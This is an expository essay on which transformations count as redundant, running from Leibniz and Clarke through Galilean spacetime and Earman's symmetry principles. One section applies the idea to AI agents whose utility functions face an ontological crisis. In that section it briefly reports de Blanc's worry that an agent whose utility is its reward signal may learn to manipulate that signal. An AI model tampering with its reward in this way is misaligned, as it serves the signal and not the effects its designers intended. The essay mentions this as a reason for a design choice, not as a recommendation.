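# Choosing which transformations count as redundancy: from absolute velocity to the symmetries of a utility function

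## What does it mean to treat a transformation as redundant?

In physics and the philosophy of physics, a redundancy is a difference between two descriptions that corresponds to no difference in what they describe. Physicists usually look for redundancies among symmetries, which are transformations that leave something unchanged, such as the shape of an object or the laws that govern it. The standard example is absolute velocity, which Isaac Newton accepted but later versions of his mechanics omit. A related problem arises in decision theory when an agent, human or artificial, has goals that refer to one picture of the world and then comes to accept another, in which some of the old distinctions no longer exist.

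If everything in the universe moved three metres to the left, including every ruler and observer, all the distances between bodies would stay the same. No measurement of one body against another could therefore reveal the move. People have long disputed whether it follows that there was no move.

In *Mr. Leibnitz's Third Paper* (1716), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibnitz argued against Newton's view that space exists independently of the bodies in it. He was writing to Samuel Clarke, an English theologian who defended that view. If Newton were right, Leibnitz argued, God could have put all the bodies somewhere else in space without changing their arrangement, for instance by exchanging East and West. Since every point of space is exactly like every other, God would have had no reason to prefer one placing to another, and Leibnitz held that nothing happens without a sufficient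 reason. He concluded that the two placings are the same, and that a universe created a year earlier would also be the same universe. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, he extended the point to motion. If God pushed the entire universe along a straight line, he wrote, that would be "a change without any change".

Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, answered that "Two things, by being exactly alike, do not cease to be Two." A man shut up in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is sailing smoothly or lying still, yet it really is doing one or the other, and a sudden stop would show it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever goes unnoticed is unreal, but a less good defence of the three-metre shift, because no sudden stop would reveal that the universe sits three metres further over. Leibnitz's argument, in turn, will not persuade a reader who doubts that everything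 has a sufficient reason. The disagreement has continued without the theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) says the irrelevance of absolute position can be understood to mean either that our descriptions contain something superfluous or that there is a fact about where things are that we cannot observe.

### Groups, orbits, invariants and quotients

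Suppose two particles lie on a line, the first at 4 metres and the second at 9. We can write this state as (4, 9). Shifting both particles three metres to the left changes the state to (1, 6). Both coordinates change, but the separation, which is the second coordinate minus the first, stays at 5 metres.

A shift can be by any distance in either direction. One shift followed by another is also a shift (three metres left and then one metre right makes two metres left), and an equal shift in the opposite direction undoes any shift. A set of changes with these two properties is called a transformation group. The orbit of a state is the set of states that the group can turn it into. For example, the orbit of (4, 9) contains (1, 6), (0, 5) and (104, 109), but not (4, 10). An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every state in an orbit. The separation between the particles is an invariant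 of the shifts, but the position of the first particle is not.

Quotienting means treating each orbit as a single possibility. If two states have the same separation, some shift carries one to the other, so each orbit has a different separation. After quotienting, it therefore takes only one number, the separation, to specify which possibility is the actual one, instead of two.

The two group properties guarantee that every state is in exactly one orbit. If shifts of up to three metres made no difference but longer shifts did, (4, 9) would be equivalent to (1, 6), and (1, 6) to (−2, 3), but (4, 9) would not be equivalent to (−2, 3). There would then be no consistent way to count the possibilities.

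We can also choose a larger group by adding reflections, which turn the line around. A reflection takes (4, 9) to (−4, −9), and a shift of 13 metres to the right then takes that to (9, 4), so the particles have swapped sides. The only invariant is now the distance between them, 5 metres, and there is no longer a fact about which particle is on the left. That may be harmless if the particles are exactly alike and nothing else is on the line, but it is a mistake if one of them is a magnet and a wall stands at the left-hand end.

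*Notes on symmetries* (Belot, 2003) defines a structure as a set of objects together with the relations among them. An automorphism of the structure is a rearrangement of the objects that preserves all of those relations. The automorphisms always form a group, and the choice of relations determines which group. For example, if the structure consists of the points of a line and only the distances between them, the automorphisms are the shifts and the reflections. If one point is also marked as the centre of the universe, the only shift that is still an automorphism is the shift by zero.

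This suggests a form of argument that Belot traces back to Plato. In a perfectly spherical cosmos with the Earth at its centre, all points on the outer surface are alike, since a rotation can carry any of them to any other. Saying that one of them marks the direction "down" adds a distinction that the sphere does not support. That counts against the distinction, but only as far as one trusts the sphere as a description of the cosmos. Belot admits that such arguments have little force in disputes about fundamentals, because the parties seldom agree on the structure to start from. Unlike Leibniz, for example, Clarke thought that the places themselves belonged in the structure.

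Belot also describes the two extremes of quotienting. If a structure's only symmetry is the one that leaves everything in place, the quotient is the same as the original structure. If symmetries connect every object to every other, the quotient has a single object. The integers in their usual order are an example of the second case, since adding a constant can carry any integer to any other and preserves the order. The single object in their quotient is "less than" itself, though no integer is less than itself. So quotienting can make true statements about a structure false as well as simplify its description. Belot notes, however, that the same construction works with any smaller group of the symmetries, so one need not quotient by all of them.

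### Symmetries of a law and symmetries of a history

So far the example has concerned states, meaning how things are at one time. A history is a whole sequence of states through time. A theory's laws allow some histories and rule out others, and the allowed histories are called the theory's solutions.

Suppose the law is that each particle keeps a constant velocity. In one solution, the first particle is at rest at 4 metres while the second starts at 9 metres and moves right at 2 metres per second. Shifting everything three metres to the left gives a different history, in which the first particle is at rest at 1 metre and the second starts at 6. The law allows this history too, so the shift is a symmetry of the law but not of the original history. If instead the law were that a spring pulls each particle towards the point zero, the shift would not be a symmetry of the law, because a particle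 can rest at zero but not three metres to the left of it.

*Symmetry and symmetry breaking*, in The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science (2003), gives everyday examples of symmetry in objects and in the laws of nature. A perfect snowflake is a symmetric object because it looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. A chair looks different after any turn short of a full circle, but it behaves the same whichever way it faces because the laws of nature are the same in all directions.

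Arguments about redundancy concern the symmetries of laws rather than of histories, because most histories have too little symmetry to be useful. Belot points out that, among the solutions for particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity, only the one with no particles is unchanged by a shift in space. If a shift counted as redundant only when it left the actual history unchanged, no shift would be redundant in a world that contains matter.

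Quotienting a single history is also a stranger operation than quotienting the set of all histories. Belot considers the philosopher Max Black's example of a universe containing only two identical iron spheres. Exchanging the spheres is a symmetry of that universe, and quotienting by it gives a world with one sphere that stands at a distance from itself. Belot thinks most people will see no reason to accept this as the only real possibility here. Quotienting the set of histories by shifts, by contrast, keeps both spheres and the distance between them, and removes only differences in where the pair is.

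Even a symmetry of the laws leaves Leibnitz's question open, as a calculation by the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens shows. Two perfectly elastic bodies of equal mass move along a line and collide. Huygens assumed that if they approach at equal speeds, they bounce back at those speeds, so velocities of (2, −2) become (−2, 2). He also assumed that a boost, which adds the same velocity to everything, turns a possible collision into a possible collision. To find out what happens when a body moving at 4 strikes one at rest, we subtract 2 from both velocities to get (2, −2). The collision turns this into (−2, 2), and adding 2 back gives (0, 4), so the moving body stops and the other moves off at 4.

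In Huygens's presentation, a sailor on a moving boat and a helper on the bank describe the same collision, and the boost translates one description into the other. As Belot observes, one can equally read the numbers as absolute velocities, and then the boost connects two different possible worlds that obey the same law. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so treating the boost as a redundancy requires a further reason.

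A usable definition of a law's symmetries has to require more than that they carry solutions to solutions. If that were enough, any reshuffling of the solutions would count as a symmetry, and a history in which the planets fall into the Sun would be equivalent to one in which they stay in orbit. Belot calls this result a disaster. Philosophers disagree about what else the definition should require.

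### Utility functions and ontological crises

An agent's world model describes the states the world can be in, how they change, and what the agent observes in each. A utility function assigns a number to each state or history in the model, with higher numbers for the ones the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it compares actions by their average utility, weighted by probability.

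Suppose two agents both use the model of the two particles on a line. One wants the separation to be as close as possible to 5 metres. Its utility function gives (4, 9) and (1, 6) the same number because it depends only on the separation. The other wants the first particle as far to the right as possible and uses that particle's coordinate as its utility, which is 4 in (4, 9) and 1 in (1, 6). If both agents become convinced that shifts are redundant, nothing changes for the first. The second must now treat (4, 9), (1, 6) and the infinitely many other shifted versions as a single possibility. Its old utility function gives that possibility every number as a value, so the agent no longer has a usable goal.

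de Blanc (2018), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a more drastic case. An agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its model with one from quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model, which may contain no reference to them at all. The utility function is a rule for turning facts about atoms into numbers, and the new model does not supply the facts. De Blanc's name for this situation is an ontological crisis, "ontology" being his word for a world model. Until the agent resolves it, the agent cannot plan, because it has no way to rank the outcomes that its new model predicts.

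De Blanc looks for a systematic translation from the old model to the new one. Utility could instead be defined over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people who build agents care about effects on the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

The agent that wanted its particle on the right is in a better position than the agent that cared about atoms, because it knows which orbit each of its old states belongs to. It still lacks a single value for each orbit. Quotienting therefore produces an unusually tractable ontological crisis, provided that the agent has quotiented by the right group.

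### Redundant descriptions and arbitrary scales

Utility functions also contain a redundancy, which is easy to confuse with redundancy in the description of the world. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each, called a positive affine rescaling, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 0, 4 and 10, an even chance of the worst or the best has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers this gamble to the middle outcome. Doubling each utility and adding 3 gives 3, 11 and 23. The gamble's expected utility is now 13, so the agent still prefers it to the middle outcome at 11. Some other changes alter the agent's choices even though they keep the three outcomes in order. Taking square roots of the original utilities gives about 0, 2 and 3.16, which lowers the gamble's expected utility to 1.58 and makes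 the agent prefer the middle outcome.

Rescaling a utility function changes the numbers but not the states of the world, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. It is harmless whatever the laws of physics are, whereas calling a shift or a boost redundant is a claim about the world that could be false. Rescaling also cannot fix the problem of the agent whose utilities for (4, 9) and (1, 6) were 4 and 1, because the two values still differ after multiplying both by any positive number and adding any constant to both. The choice of a utility scale is therefore irrelevant to the problem of choosing a transformation group, which concerns redundancy in the description of the world.

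### How the choice of group can go wrong

The group may be too small. Suppose all shifts are redundant, but an agent treats only shifts by a whole number of metres as redundant. It will count (4, 9) and (4.5, 9.5) as separate possibilities. It may then prefer one to the other and spend effort moving both particles half a metre, even though this changes nothing.

A group that is too large removes differences that matter. If we add all uniform stretchings of the line to the shifts, (4, 9) falls into the same orbit as (8, 18), although the separation has doubled. Quotienting by this larger group leaves only which particle is on the left, or that they coincide. The distance between separated particles is lost, so an agent that wants them 5 metres apart can no longer state its goal.

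Or the transformation may be only approximately a symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how physicists' theories for low energies can have symmetries that the deeper theory lacks, because the terms that break them are too small to matter at those energies. Similarly, there might be a very weak pull towards the point zero on the line. A shift of three metres would then change the particles' motion by less than anyone could measure, so it would be natural to treat the shift as redundant. But a thousand such shifts add up to three kilometres, and over that distance the pull might be obvious.

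## How did physics drop absolute velocity and keep absolute acceleration?

A theory can include absolute acceleration without absolute velocity, though this seems impossible because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. Newton believed that bodies have both, and he introduced absolute space to define them. His laws turned out to need only absolute acceleration, but no one described a space and time with absolute acceleration and no absolute velocity until the twentieth century.

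### Newton's case for absolute space

In the Scholium between the definitions and the laws of motion in *The Principia* (1687, translated 1999), Newton distinguished absolute space, which is the same everywhere and never moves, from relative spaces, such as the inside of a ship, which people mark out by reference to bodies. Absolute motion is a body's passage from one part of absolute space to another. In his example, the Earth carries a ship east at 10,010 units, the ship sails west at 10, and a sailor on deck walks east at 1. The sailor moves west at 9 units relative to the Earth, but his true velocity is 10,010 − 10 + 1 = 10,001 units east.

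Nobody can see the parts of absolute space, and Newton admitted that there may be no body at rest in it from which to measure. He therefore looked for signs of true motion in the properties, causes and effects of motion. A nut's kernel moves when its shell moves, even if it is at rest relative to the shell, so a body's true motion is not its motion relative to its surroundings. Newton also argued that a body's true motion changes only when a force acts on that body, while its relative motion can also change when a force acts on something else. For example, when a train leaves a station, the station's motion relative to the train changes although nothing has pushed the station.

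The argument from effects uses a bucket of water on a long, twisted cord. When the cord began to unwind, the bucket turned but the water did not, and its surface stayed flat. The bucket gradually set the water turning too, and the water drew away from the middle and climbed the sides. It climbed highest once it was turning as fast as the bucket, when the two were at rest relative to each other. The surface was flat when the relative motion was greatest and most hollow when there was none, so motion relative to the bucket can't be what makes the water climb.

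Newton's bucket experiment counts against the French philosopher René Descartes, who defined a body's motion in the proper sense relative to the bodies immediately touching it. The water could still be climbing because it rotates relative to something further away, such as the stars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Views on Space, Time, and Motion*, people have often misread the bucket as a proof that absolute motion exists. Newton's opponents already granted that true motion differs from relative motion. Newton wanted to show that the only workable account of true motion refers to absolute places, and the bucket is the last of his five arguments for this.

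Newton then described two balls with a cord between them, revolving about their common centre in an immense vacuum. There is nothing outside them to compare them with, but we can work out how fast they revolve from the tension in the cord. Suppose each ball has a mass of 1 kilogram and circles 1 metre from the centre. If the tension is 9 newtons, the pair turns at 3 radians per second, or about once every two seconds. To find the direction, we push equally on opposite faces of the two balls. If the tension rises, we pushed them the way they were already going. Newton added that if there were distant bodies like the fixed stars, we could not tell by watching whether they or the balls were revolving, but we could tell from the tension in the cord.

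In both examples, we can detect rotation, which involves acceleration because a body moving in a circle constantly changes direction. We can't measure velocity through absolute space in either one. Newton still seemed to need that velocity, because acceleration is change of velocity, velocity is change of place over time, and a change of place seems to require places that last from one moment to the next. He wrote that we can determine "whole and absolute motions" only by unmoving places.

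### Leibnitz and Clarke on a moving universe

Leibnitz argued against those lasting places. He held that space is only the order of things that exist together, so he denied that pushing the entire universe along a straight line would change anything.

In *Dr. Clarke's Third Reply*, Clarke had already objected that if this were right, God could move the whole material world at any speed and then stop it suddenly without anything receiving a shock, which he thought absurd. In *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, he complained that Leibnitz had never answered the point and added a case that Newton's bucket suggests: if the whole universe rotated, all its parts would tend to fly outwards. He also argued that if motion were only a relation to other bodies, the parts of the spinning Sun would lose this tendency as soon as God annihilated all the matter around it.

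The shock is weaker evidence than Clarke believed. Stopping a ship moving at 10 metres per second throws its passengers forward, but suddenly setting a resting ship moving backwards at 10 metres per second would throw them forward in the same way. The jolt depends on the change in velocity, not on the velocity beforehand. It also depends on the hull stopping before the passengers do. Newton's Corollary VI implies that nobody would feel anything if God slowed every particle in the universe equally and at the same moment.

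Clarke's rotating universe is a more serious difficulty for Leibnitz, because rotation gives different accelerations to different parts of the same body. But this too is evidence for absolute acceleration and doesn't show whether uniform motion in a straight line is absolute.

Leibnitz's physics also fitted badly with his view of space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* explains that he thought a body needed a certain amount of force to have or keep a given velocity, so each body really had a definite amount of motion. If that were so, there would be one correct standard of rest, the one by which bodies' velocities matched the forces they really had. Clarke noticed that Leibnitz had been driven to acknowledge a difference between "absolute real Motion and relative Motion", and left readers to judge whether this conceded the argument about space.

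Neither Clarke nor Leibnitz proposed treating absolute velocity and absolute acceleration differently. Clarke used the effects of acceleration to defend absolute velocity as well, and Leibnitz's theory of space eliminated the places that seemed to be needed to define either.

### Corollary V

Newton himself proved the result that separates absolute velocity from absolute acceleration. According to Corollary V to his laws, bodies in an enclosed space move among themselves in the same way whether the space is at rest or moves uniformly in a straight line without rotating. Huygens had assumed much the same in 1656 for colliding bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Newton first listed the result among his laws, in a manuscript of 1684, and then realised he could derive it from the others.

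In modern notation, let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of two bodies at time t. A boost by a constant velocity u replaces each position x with x + ut. The separation of the bodies is the same as before, because the added terms cancel:

(x₂ + ut) − (x₁ + ut) = x₂ − x₁

The velocity of each body changes from v to v + u. Their relative velocity, v₂ − v₁, stays the same for the same reason as the separation. The acceleration of each body also stays the same, because u is constant and adding it to a velocity doesn't affect the rate at which that velocity changes.

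Newton's second law equates a body's mass times its acceleration with the force on it. Suppose the force depends only on separations and relative velocities, as the pull of gravity and the friction between two surfaces do. Then for the first body the law has the form

m₁a₁ = F(x₂ − x₁, v₂ − v₁)

and the boost leaves every quantity in it unchanged. If the original history satisfies the law, so does the boosted one. The same reasoning works for any number of bodies in three dimensions.

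The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this result to Newton's conception of force as something we define and measure solely by its power to accelerate bodies. The result also depends on what forces there are, because the general form of Newton's laws allows a force's strength to depend on absolute velocity. A spring that became stiffer the faster it moved through absolute space could still obey the second law and pull equally hard on both ends. Wallace (2016), in *Fundamental and emergent geometry in Newtonian physics*, gives the example of a world with a universal frictional force, in which a system's velocity relative to absolute space directly affects how it moves. People in that world could find out what was at rest by leaving an object alone and waiting for it to stop.

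### Two masses on a spring

Suppose two 1-kilogram masses lie on a frictionless line, joined by a light spring with a natural length of 1 metre. The spring has a stiffness of about 4.93 newtons per metre, so the masses oscillate once every two seconds. We hold them at 0 and 1.4 metres, stretching the spring by 0.4 metres, and let go. The masses move together until the spring is compressed by 0.4 metres, then move apart again, while their midpoint stays at 0.7 metres.

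Their positions at time t are

x₁ = 0.2 − 0.2 cos(πt)

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.2 cos(πt)

For the second history, we add 10t to both positions, so the whole arrangement moves right at 10 metres per second while it oscillates. The table compares the first second of the two histories.

| Time (s) | Positions at rest (m) | Positions boosted (m) | Separation in both (m) | Left mass's velocity at rest (m/s) | Left mass's velocity boosted (m/s) | Left mass's acceleration in both (m/s²) |
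|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1.4 | 0 and 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 10 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 5.2 and 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 10.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 and 1.0 | 10.4 and 11.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | −1.97 |

At the start, the spring pulls with a force of 4.93 × 0.4, or 1.97 newtons, which is the force needed to give a 1-kilogram mass the acceleration in the last column. The force is the same in the boosted history because the spring's length is the same. An observer travelling with the masses would see them oscillate at the same rate and by the same amount in both histories.

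The boosted pair's extra 100 joules of kinetic energy don't reveal its motion, because the surplus stays constant throughout the oscillation and doesn't affect the spring. The pair could release the energy by hitting a wall, but the damage would depend on its velocity relative to the wall.

Newton applied this reasoning to the solar system. In Tycho Brahe's model, the Sun orbits the Earth while the other planets orbit the Sun. In Kepler's, all the planets, including the Earth, orbit the Sun. The two models can agree on the relative positions of the bodies at every moment, but Newton could still decide between them, because a system's centre of gravity doesn't accelerate unless something outside acts on it, and the Sun is so massive that it always stays close to that centre. He couldn't determine whether the centre itself was at rest or moving uniformly, and Corollary V showed him that he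 didn't need to know.

### Building a spacetime without places that last

If no law uses absolute velocity, we would like to describe space and time without it. If we simply deleted absolute space, we would lose the facts about acceleration too, so we can instead begin with very little structure and add only what the laws need.

An event is something that happens at one place and one moment, such as a snap of the fingers. Spacetime is the collection of all points at which an event could occur. We first add to it a fact about which events are simultaneous. This divides spacetime into slices, each containing everything that happens at one moment. Within each slice we add ordinary Euclidean distances, so there is a fact about how far apart two bodies are at noon. Between slices we add the elapsed time, so there is a fact about how long after noon something happens.

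If we leave out one dimension of space, we can picture the slices as a pack of cards. Each card is the whole of space at one moment, and higher cards are later moments. A small body's history is a path that goes up through the pack and crosses each card at one point.

So far nothing connects a point on one card with a point on another. Newtonian spacetime adds these connections, which we can picture as vertical pins through the pack, each marking the same place at different times. The history of a body at rest runs along a pin, while that of a moving body slopes away from the pins at an angle that is larger the faster it moves.

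In Galilean spacetime, there is no fact about whether two events at different times happen in the same place. Different times are connected in a weaker way, by a standard for which paths through spacetime are straight. Mathematicians call a standard of straightness without lengths and angles an affine structure. The straight paths that extend through time are the histories of bodies on which no force acts, so Newton's first law requires this structure.

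These ingredients are enough to build the whole structure. *Axiomatization of Galilean Spacetime*, an article in the philosophy journal Dialectica, does so from three relations between events: one event lies between two others on a straight line, two events are simultaneous, and two simultaneous events are as far apart as another two simultaneous with them. The article proves, rather than assumes, that the events can be given suitable numerical coordinates.

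Suppose we push the pack sideways so that each card slides one millimetre further than the card below. The distances on each card don't change, nor do the order and spacing of the cards. Every straight path is still straight, although it leans at a different angle. This is what a boost does to spacetime. The pins of Newtonian spacetime would lean too, and would no longer mark the same place at different times. A boost therefore changes the structure of Newtonian spacetime but not that of Galilean spacetime.

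### Why a bend is a fact and a slope is not

Suppose a body is at 0 metres at the start, 3 metres after one second and 10 metres after two. To find how much its path bends, we draw a straight line through the first two events and extend it to the third time slice. The line reaches that slice at 6 metres, 4 metres short of the body. Both points are on the same slice, so the distance between them is well defined.

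If we boost everything by −3 metres per second, the body's positions become 0, 0 and 4. The straight line now reaches the third slice at 0, and the gap is still 4 metres. If we boost by 10 metres per second instead, the positions become 0, 13 and 30, the line arrives at 26, and again the gap is 4. In general, when the slices are one second apart the gap is

x(2) − 2x(1) + x(0)

and a boost adds 2u − 2u + 0 to this, which is nothing. If we take slices a very short time h apart and divide the gap by h², the result approaches the acceleration at that moment.

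The body's velocity over the first second was 3 metres per second before any boost, 0 after one boost and 13 after the other. To say which is correct, we would need the distance between the body's positions at the start and end of that second. Those two events are on different slices, and Galilean spacetime defines no spatial distance between them. A path therefore has a slope only relative to another path that we have chosen to call vertical.

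Acceleration is still change of velocity, but Newton wrongly assumed that a change can be definite only if the quantities before and after it are. The number of days between two festivals is the same on every calendar, though the numbers of the years they fall in depend on where the calendar starts. Likewise, the difference between a body's earlier and later velocities is the same in every boosted description, and Galilean spacetime defines that difference without defining either velocity. It also defines the velocity of one body relative to another, which is the difference between the slopes of their paths.

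Newton's two balls show that physics can drop absolute velocity and still explain everything he wanted to explain. The balls' paths through spacetime wind around each other like the strands of a rope. A boost can tilt the rope but can't straighten its strands, so each ball has an acceleration of 9 metres per second squared in every boosted description. This acceleration accounts for the 9 newtons of tension in the cord. The water in the bucket climbs the sides for the same reason. Both explanations depend on the bends in the paths and don't require a place that persists through time.

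### The two groups of symmetries

The difference between the two spacetimes also appears in the transformations that preserve them. If we set mirror reflections aside, the symmetries of Newtonian spacetime are

x → Rx + a

t → t + b

where R is a fixed rotation, a is a shift in space and b is a shift in time. It takes seven numbers to specify one of these transformations: three for the rotation, three for the shift in space and one for the shift in time. They can change the direction of a body's velocity, but only by turning everything else too, and they never change its speed.

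Galilean spacetime has all of these symmetries and the boosts as well:

x → Rx + ut + a

t → t + b

The velocity u has three components, so specifying a transformation now takes ten numbers. A body's velocity v becomes Rv + u. Since u can be anything, the group can turn any velocity into any other, which means all velocities are in one orbit. The body's acceleration only rotates, so its magnitude is invariant.

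The larger group also removes the notion of being in the same place at different times. Suppose Newton's sailor snaps his fingers twice, one unit of time apart. The two snaps are 10,001 units apart relative to absolute space, 9 units apart relative to the Earth, 1 unit apart relative to the ship, and in the same place relative to the sailor. Boosts relate these standards to one another. Every Galilean symmetry preserves the time between the snaps, but boosts can change the distance. For any two events that are not simultaneous, some boost makes them happen in the same place.

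These transformations, each specified by ten numbers, are also the symmetries that Wallace gives for Newton's equations when the forces depend only on the distances between particles. Galilean spacetime therefore has the same symmetries as the laws, whereas the symmetries of Newtonian spacetime don't include boosts. *Axiomatization of Galilean Spacetime* gives a larger group, whose transformations each take twelve numbers to specify. Its axioms determine which lengths are equal but not how many metres long they are, so the group also includes stretching all distances by one factor and all times by another. Fixing units of length and time brings the number back to ten.

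### From inertial frames to spacetime

Newton believed that each of the uniformly moving spaces in Corollary V had a definite velocity through absolute space, although no experiment could reveal it. For him, the corollary limited only what we can find out about motion.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach blamed Newton's failure to go further on an age "deficient in epistemological critique". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this explanation, since Leibniz had that critical attitude and still understood force less well than Newton. It suggests that the mathematics was the greater obstacle. To do without absolute space, one has to take a whole class of equivalent standards of rest as basic, without choosing any of them as the real one. Such an abstract idea of geometry only became available in the nineteenth century.

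Among Newton's contemporaries, Huygens came closest to dropping absolute velocity while keeping absolute acceleration. He thought that mechanics depended only on differences of velocity. If opposite points on the rim of a spinning wheel move at 5 and −5 metres per second, their velocities differ by 10. If the wheel also travels at 20 metres per second, the velocities become 25 and 15, which still differ by 10. The wheel's rotation is therefore absolute even if its velocity as a whole is not. But Huygens left this view in manuscripts that nobody published for two centuries. In 1748 the mathematician Leonhard Euler argued that the laws of motion require facts about which directions are the same at different times and which motions are uniform. He too failed to see that one could have these facts without absolute velocity.

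Physicists returned to the problem in the late nineteenth century by asking what the law of inertia means. A body with no forces on it moves uniformly in a straight line, but that motion has to be relative to something. In 1870 the German mathematician Carl Neumann proposed that the law holds relative to a "body Alpha" somewhere in the universe, which was almost as mysterious as absolute space. His treatment of time was more useful. We can always define equal times as those in which a particular free body covers equal distances, so that body moves uniformly by definition. But if a second free body also covers equal distances in those times, that is a discovery.

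Ludwig Lange applied the same idea to straightness in 1885. We can always choose coordinates in which any two bodies move in straight lines. Lange therefore used three free bodies, thrown from a single point in directions that don't lie in one plane, to define what he called an inertial system. The law of inertia then makes the testable prediction that any fourth free body will also move uniformly in a straight line in that system.

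In 1884, the engineer James Thomson defined an inertial frame in a way that applied to bodies with forces acting on them. But a spinning platform could satisfy his definition if the outward tendency of objects on it counted as a force. R. F. Muirhead excluded this case in 1887 by requiring every force to have an equal and opposite reaction on another body, which the outward force lacks.

An inertial frame does qualify, and so does every frame moving uniformly relative to it. We may call any of these frames "at rest". Newton's laws hold in all of them, so the laws neither have nor need a single frame that they are really about.

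Galilean spacetime represents what all inertial frames have in common. Wallace defines it as a set of events with a family of coordinate systems related by Galilean transformations. A feature belongs to the spacetime if it is the same in all of these coordinate systems; otherwise it belongs only to the description.

This final step came after Einstein, in the 1960s and 1970s, when several physicists and philosophers used the geometry developed for general relativity to describe the Newtonian theory it had replaced. Wallace credits Andrzej Trautman, Howard Stein and John Earman, among others. Some writers still use the title of Stein's 1967 essay, *Newtonian Space-Time*, as the name for the spacetime with no standard of rest, though Newton would have rejected that spacetime. Naming it after Galileo is not ideal either. He seems to have thought that steady circular motion, such as that of the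 rotating Earth, was as undetectable as rest, but no transformation in the Galilean group sets a body at rest spinning.

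## What do Earman's two principles require?

Boosts are symmetries of Newton's laws and of Galilean spacetime, but not of Newtonian spacetime. In *World Enough and Space-Time* (1989), the philosopher John Earman turned this kind of comparison into a general test for theories of motion. It consists of two principles:

- SP1: Any dynamical symmetry of a theory is a spacetime symmetry of that theory.
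- SP2: Any spacetime symmetry of a theory is a dynamical symmetry of that theory.

Dynamical symmetries preserve a theory's laws, while spacetime symmetries preserve the geometry it ascribes to space and time. If a theory satisfies both of Earman's principles, its laws and its geometry have the same symmetries. As Bryan Roberts notes in *Philosophy of Symmetry*, Earman called the principles "conditions of adequacy on theories of motion". He didn't think they were true by definition. A theory can violate them, and a violation is a reason to change the theory.

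### Moving the matter and leaving the geometry in place

Earman's definitions divide a history into geometry and matter. Bamonti and Gomes, in a later revision of their 2024 paper *Rethinking Symmetry Principles and Partial Observables With Reference Frames*, quote his notation, in which a history is

⟨M, A₁, A₂, …, P₁, P₂, …⟩

Here M is the collection of spacetime points, the As are the geometry (distances, times, the standard of straightness) and the Ps are the particles and fields. Let Φ be a smooth, reversible rearrangement of the points of M, such as a three-metre shift or a boost. If we drag the matter along with Φ and leave the geometry where it was, we get

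⟨M, A₁, A₂, …, ΦP₁, ΦP₂, …⟩

Φ is a dynamical symmetry if this procedure turns every history the laws allow into another that they allow. Φ is a spacetime symmetry if dragging the geometry leaves it unchanged, so that ΦA₁ = A₁, ΦA₂ = A₂ and so on.

We can picture the geometry as lines printed on a sheet of paper, with space running across the page and time running up it. A transparent sheet on top shows the paths of the bodies. A boost is a dynamical symmetry if, when we boost only the transparent sheet, the laws allow the new paths against the old print. It is a spacetime symmetry if boosting the printed sheet leaves the print unchanged.

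This definition requires Φ to move matter by the same rule in every history, so not every permutation of the solutions is a symmetry.

The definition assumes that we know what to count as geometry, and Roberts objects that it doesn't say what justifies the division. In general relativity, for example, matter affects the geometry of spacetime, so the geometry belongs among the Ps. That leaves hardly any fixed structure, and every smooth rearrangement counts as both kinds of symmetry. The principles are more informative about theories like Newton's, in which nothing affects the geometry.

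### Testing Newtonian and Galilean spacetime

Newton's laws allow the boosted history of the two masses on a spring, so the boost is a dynamical symmetry. In Newtonian spacetime, the boost tilts the lines that mark the same place at different times, so it is not a spacetime symmetry and SP1 fails. Galilean spacetime has no such lines, so the boost doesn't violate SP1 there.

A theory that violates SP1 includes geometry that its laws don't use, while a theory that violates SP2 has laws that depend on geometry it doesn't include. Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, illustrates a failure of SP2 with a theory of a single particle that oscillates about the origin of a plane, even though the theory's geometry gives the plane no special point.

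Suppose the particle moves along one line through the origin, and the law is that its acceleration is −x, where x is its position in metres. One solution is x = cos t. The particle starts at 1 metre with an acceleration of −1, as the law requires. If we shift this path three metres to the right, it becomes x = 3 + cos t. The particle now starts at 4 metres, still with an acceleration of −1, but the law requires −4. The shift is therefore not a dynamical symmetry, although it is a spacetime symmetry because all points of an unmarked plane are alike.

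Belot calls this cheating, because the theory relies on a special point without "being willing to pay the ontological price". Either of two changes restores SP2. We can add the special point to the geometry, so that the shift no longer preserves it. Or we can add a heavy post at the origin and rewrite the law so that the particle's acceleration depends on its distance from the post. Because the post is matter, the shift moves it along with the particle, which makes the shift a dynamical symmetry.

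The principles favour Galilean spacetime only under some laws. In Wallace's imaginary world with universal friction, an object left alone slows down until it is at absolute rest. A boost would turn an object at rest into one that coasts forever at a constant speed, which the laws of that world forbid. The table compares that world with ours as Newton described it, leaving aside mirror reflections and time reversal.

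| Laws | Newtonian spacetime | Galilean spacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's laws with gravity and springs | SP1 fails because of boosts; SP2 holds | Both hold |
| The same with universal friction | Both hold | SP1 holds; SP2 fails because of boosts |

If gravity were the only force and all bodies were point particles, we could multiply all distances in a solution by 4 and all times by 8 and get another solution. This is Kepler's rule that a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to go round. This scaling would be a dynamical symmetry that doesn't preserve distances, so SP1 would fail even in Galilean spacetime. The springs prevent this because a spring with a natural length of 1 metre breaks the symmetry.

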